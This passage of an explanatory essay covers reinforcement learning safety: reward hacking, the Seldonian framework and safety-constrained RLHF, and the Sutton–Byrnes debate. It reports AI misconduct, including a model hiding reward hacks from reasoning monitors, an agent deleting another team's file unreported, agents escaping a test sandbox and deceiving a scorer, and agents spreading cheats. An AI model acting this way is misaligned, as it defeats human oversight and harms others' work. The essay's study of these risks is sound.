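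Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to fix a bug and finds the faulty function on step 12. If this is the only one of four attempts to succeed, comparing the attempts gives all 50 steps the same credit of 0.75, including any that wasted time. A good critic could assign credit more precisely. If it estimated the chance of success at 0.3 before step 12 and 0.7 afterwards, the TD error for that step would be 0.4 with no discounting, and the agent could learn from it immediately.

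The return of delayed reward has made Barto and Sutton's old problem relevant again. TD learning, their solution to it, may also return if developers can train critics accurate enough to justify the computing resources they use. DeepSeek's objection about half-finished reasoning also applies to half-finished projects, although a failed test gives a critic more information than an unfinished argument does.

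### When the agent games the reward

An agent asked to make a program pass its tests can repair the program, edit the tests, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. If the reward depends only on the test results, all three approaches earn the same reward, and a policy-gradient update reinforces whichever one the agent tried. Getting the reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose is called reward hacking. It is one reason RL is prominent in debates about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

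Penalizing a model for hacking, or taking shortcuts, is difficult. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

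If hacks rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The update had made talk of hacking less probable, but a successful hack still earned its reward. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The experiment was small and not part of any product, but it matters for safety because people who monitor a model often rely on reading its reasoning. Google cited it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

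Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, covering 20 models on 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives some of the cheating rates; those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal's article.

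| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large gaps are too large for chance to explain, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Training with rewards evidently does not have to produce frequent cheating. It is not clear from the rates which part of the training made the difference, though, and a model that rarely cheats in these 25 scenarios may cheat in others. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

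In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Faisal also reports an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

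Agents can also pick up a cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Developers who remove a cheat from training may therefore still meet it when their agents work together.

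Researchers at competing companies now work together to study how RL training produces bad traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in RL training make a given trait more common. The framework is meant to let developers change the pressure that produces a bad trait instead of suppressing the trait after it appears.

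### Sutton's objection

Sutton doubts that language models are the right starting point. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they imitate people and have no real goal. He said that predicting the next token does not change the world, and that a model that has only learned what people would say cannot find out whether it was the right thing to say. Sutton thinks intelligence comes from acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, as animals do.

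Sutton took the argument further in July 2026, when he and Khurram Javed founded their company, Oak Lab. Constantin quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "a thorough reworking". The company's approach is based on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any model to learn everything about it beforehand. Cole (2026) explains in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each experience as it happens, without storing or replaying data. The company's eventual aim is a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan this way.

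An obvious objection is that Sutton's description fits pretraining much better than the training that follows. R1-Zero tried answers, received rewards and changed its policy, which is reinforcement learning by his own definition. When Patel raised mathematics in the interview, Sutton accepted that a model could have the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics a special case, because a proof follows from its assumptions by computation, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned from experience.

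That concession has since become more important. In 2026 language models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they cannot have copied the proofs, because no one had written them. Training by reward on top of imitation has gone much further than one would expect from Sutton's criticism.

Sutton's point about experience is harder to dismiss. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before they release it. An agent can keep notes about a mistake, but its policy stays the same unless someone trains it again. Sutton wants an agent to keep learning for as long as it acts, as the pole-balancing controller did. Oak Lab was still in its earliest stages when Cole wrote about it, so the case for Sutton's alternative rests on argument for now.

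## Safety research and differing views among Barto and his students, 2017–2026

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to do harm. The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. The agent will accept some harm for a higher reward if the penalty is too small, and may achieve very little if it is too large. Even a well-chosen penalty gives no assurance that the policy an algorithm learns from limited data will be safe. Philip Thomas, who finished his doctorate under Barto in 2015, has worked on algorithms that provide this assurance.

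### Limiting the probability of harm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed that the users of a learning algorithm should be able to define bad behaviour for themselves and set a limit on its probability. Barto was one of the six authors. The idea was Thomas's, and Barto gave early guidance. They named such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories. A Seldonian algorithm satisfies

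Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it produces from D. The function g measures bad behaviour and is above zero when there is too much of it. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning an unacceptable policy. This limit applies to the chance that unlucky data will make a dangerous policy look safe, not to how often the policy misbehaves. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* explains that the limit is not zero because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

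The algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and pass a safety test. It then runs the test on the other part, because a search through thousands of policies will turn up some that look safe on the first part only by luck. The test calculates an upper bound on g from the second part. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the user can keep the existing policy.

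Suppose g is the change in a daily score for low blood sugar, and the test has 100 days of data. The candidate lowers the score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For δ = 0.05, Student's t-test gives an upper bound of −0.02 + 1.66 × 0.2/√100 = 0.013. This is above zero, so the algorithm rejects the candidate. The candidate looked safer than the current policy, but 100 days are too few to be confident. With 400 days and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is −0.02 + 1.65 × 0.2/√400 = −0.0035, and the candidate passes.

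All these days come from the old policy, since nobody has tried the new one on a patient. The algorithm therefore gives more weight to days on which the old policy acted as the new one would. If the old policy chose a certain dose half the time and the new one would choose it 80% of the time, a day with that dose counts as 1.6 days. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Thomas and his co-authors cite a 2001 paper on it by Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Sanjoy Dasgupta.

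They tried the method on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that broke the constraint. A similar algorithm without the constraint often returned one that did, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar.

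The algorithm found better policies using one to five months of data, which matters because an algorithm that always answered "no solution found" would also have a perfect safety record. The safety result is strong, since 200 trials without a failure would happen only about 5% of the time if the true failure rate were 1.5%. But Thomas and colleagues ran the trials in a simulator and did not intend the algorithm for clinical use. They also call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its guarantee relies on a convenient approximation, such as a t-test's assumption that averages follow a bell curve.

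The framework also covers supervised learning. Three standard algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. On average, the algorithms overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. A Seldonian algorithm kept the gap within the 0.05 points its user allowed.

Users only have to recognise the harm, not know what causes it. A doctor can mark the days on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low without knowing which settings of an insulin pump would prevent it. But a user watching glucose readings will not see that a policy is also making the patient gain weight. Thomas and his co-authors say they have not solved the problem of bad behaviour that the user never considered. Barto also warns on his university web page that an RL agent can learn unsafe behaviour "that the system's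 designers never even thought of".

### A safety test for language models

Thomas and Scott Niekum, another of Barto's students, have since extended this approach to learning from human preferences. In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (2025), Tse, Thomas and Niekum limited the probability that such training leaves an agent worse than when it started, and tested their method on simulated control tasks. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, including Niekum and Thomas, then applied the Seldonian framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025).

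Ordinary RLHF often uses a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a very helpful reply can make up for being somewhat harmful. Chittepu's team separated the two. They trained a reward model on comparisons of which reply was more helpful, and a cost model on comparisons of which was more harmful. The language model had to maximise the reward while meeting the condition

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ

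The threshold τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. The second term is a safety margin, which makes the trained model more likely to pass the final test. The training update is a version of Williams's REINFORCE, with a penalty for cost subtracted from the reward. The penalty automatically grows while the model violates the condition and shrinks once the model meets it. After training, the model answers prompts held back from training, and the cost model scores the replies. If the upper bound on the average cost is above τ, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

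In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. A method that failed 10% of the time, the most that δ allows, would get through 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.042), so the result is fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 10%. It doesn't show that the rate is much lower, because a method that failed 5% of the time would have no failures in about one in five sets of 30 trials. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials are evidence that training with a margin produces models the cost model rates as safe, but they provide little evidence of how well the test catches unsafe ones.

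The team compared their method with Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that also uses a separate cost model but has no margin or final test. Models with 3 billion parameters answered 100 new prompts, and GPT-4 judged the replies. It rated the new method's replies more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, with 15 ties. On harmlessness, the new method won 46, lost 29 and tied 25. The lead in helpfulness is unlikely to be chance, but the evidence on harmlessness is weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally harmless.

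In another comparison, Chittepu and colleagues tested stricter thresholds. Safe RLHF met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. They ran each method only once per threshold, so the comparison illustrates the value of the margin but doesn't measure either method's reliability.

The guarantee limits only the average score from the cost model, so it is weaker than the word "safe" suggests. If 99 replies score −5 and one very harmful reply scores 20, the average is −4.75, well below the threshold of zero. That threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. A model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but Chittepu's team left them out.

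The cost model can also be wrong. A language model trained to lower its cost score may learn to produce harmful replies that the cost model rates as harmless. These replies would also pass the final test, because the same cost model scores it. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, but people trying to misuse a model will look for different ones. The team acknowledges this and leaves it to later research. They tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

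### Public views on the risks

Barto used the attention from the Turing Award in March 2025 to criticise AI companies. He told the *Financial Times* that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was bad engineering practice, according to heise's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*. He said engineers should try to reduce a technology's harmful effects, and that he did not see AI companies doing so. He also objected to the profit motive behind building huge data centres and charging for the software.

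In a joint interview the same month, however, he and Sutton said that current fears of AI were overblown, as reported in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*. They accepted that very intelligent systems could cause serious upheaval while society adjusts. Barto expected AI to improve many parts of life, "assuming sufficient caution is taken".

These positions are compatible if Barto sees the danger mainly as careless engineering. His web page supports that reading. He writes that RL can cause harm if people deploy it carelessly, but also that engineers have used optimisation for hundreds of years and have developed ways to manage its risks. He wants them to adapt those practices to RL. When Brodsky interviewed him, he called alignment "a non-trivial problem" for which he had no prescription. He advised designers to specify rewards carefully, and said he saw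 no use in making human-level intelligence a goal. Liu (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, reports that Barto told the conference in June 2026 that RL would be central to truly autonomous, self-improving AI.

Niekum is more worried, and in 2023 he signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He explained on American public radio, in remarks reprinted by UMass Amherst, that a robot rewarded for every inch it rises off the ground might fetch a ladder instead of learning to jump, and scratch something on the way. He worried that self-driving cars or AI weapons might follow instructions just as literally. Bruno Castro da Silva, who worked on the Seldonian paper, has raised a more immediate concern, that many people will probably lose their jobs to robots.

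Sutton has gone furthest in the other direction. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a 2023 conference that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. He told Axios that human-level AI was a chance to bring new "minds" into the world without biological evolution. In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that fear of AI was "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", as quoted in the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

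Some people may well profit from fear of AI, but that doesn't affect whether Niekum's robot would fetch the ladder. Sutton and Niekum both studied under Barto and agree about how RL works, but they disagree about what a much more capable agent would do with the reward people gave it.

### The argument over reward

In 2021 Sutton and Satinder Singh, both former students of Barto, published *Reward is enough* with Precup and David Silver, both former students of Sutton. They argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, since even a simple goal in a complex world may require a wide range of skills. An agent rewarded only for a shop's profits, for example, might have to learn to forecast demand, negotiate with suppliers and write advertisements.

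The thesis is about ability and does not specify which reward will produce an agent that people want. The shopkeeping agent might also learn to cheat its customers. Singh and Barto's experiments in 2009 had shown how much a small change in reward can change an agent's behaviour.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that future agents will learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. They argue that human raters limit what an agent can discover, because a rater judges an action before seeing its consequences and may reject a good idea that looks strange. They prefer rewards that measure consequences, such as exam results or a patient's resting heart rate.

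A fixed measure of this kind would be hard to steer, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that adapts to its user. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements:

r = w₁ × steps walked + w₂ × hours slept + w₃ × change in resting heart rate

If a user asks to become fitter, the system picks starting weights and the agent learns to maximise r. If the user then reports feeling exhausted, the system lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep, because it adjusts the weights to maximise the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton compare r to an intrinsic reward that serves a larger objective, and cite a 2004 paper on intrinsic motivation by Nuttapong Chentanez, Barto and Singh.

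Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this kind of learning will increase some risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. They also expect three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People can correct a bad reward step by step, so that an agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward before it used up the Earth's resources. And experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI's self-improvement. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

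The last of these benefits is the weakest. A drug trial does take years, but much AI research consists of writing and running software. Silver and Sutton themselves report that AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, generated a hundred million mathematical proofs by interacting with a proof checker.

Steven Byrnes (2025) criticised the other two in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes, who works full-time on the alignment of RL agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. But he argues that an agent could game any of the proposed rewards, for example by fastening the user's step counter to a paint shaker or bribing whoever marks the Spanish exam. He says adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because a capable agent could pressure or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. He also argues that it doesn't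 matter how cleverly the system chooses the reward weights if every set of weights leads to dangerous behaviour.

His second argument concerns the critic, or learned value function, which an agent uses to judge plans because the real reward arrives only after it acts. The critic and the real reward can disagree in situations the agent has never met. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because of their present values, even though taking it would be rewarding. An agent could similarly have learned values that its designers never intended, and might act to protect them. If it planned to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, a correction after it acted would come too late.

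Developers deal with such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes accepts that this works and will keep working for some time, but he expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing. He considers today's language models a poor guide because they learn much of their decent behaviour from human text. An agent that learned almost entirely from experience would lack that influence, as well as the social instincts that make most people care about one another. If he is right, the kind of AI that Sutton prefers would be harder to make safe than language models.

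The best reply to Byrnes is that he imagines an agent already powerful enough to defeat its users, whereas real agents become capable gradually. A weak agent that tampers with a step counter will probably get caught, and its designers can then change the reward and watch for similar tampering. Silver made part of this case on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said a system that responded to people's distress would change course as soon as it caused any, but added that an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has found one.

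This reply holds only if the warning signs are visible, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The low rates of cheating in some language models suggest that developers can discourage bad behaviour. But when Google accidentally penalised talk of shortcuts in one model's reasoning, the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them. The penalty had hidden the problem, as Byrnes fears, although that model was not planning to escape control.

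Thomas's safety test could strengthen the reply, since it would stop a bad policy before release instead of correcting it afterwards. But it works best for a policy that then stays fixed, and Sutton wants agents that never stop learning, so each update would need its own test. With δ = 0.01, an agent that made 100 updates could have as much as a 63% chance of at least one unsafe update, if the errors were independent. Lowering δ to 0.0001 would reduce the total risk to about 1% and require only about two and a half times as much test data per update. The test also assumes that the agent will go on meeting the kinds of situations in which it was tested, which is harder to satisfy because an agent that learns by exploring will keep reaching new ones.
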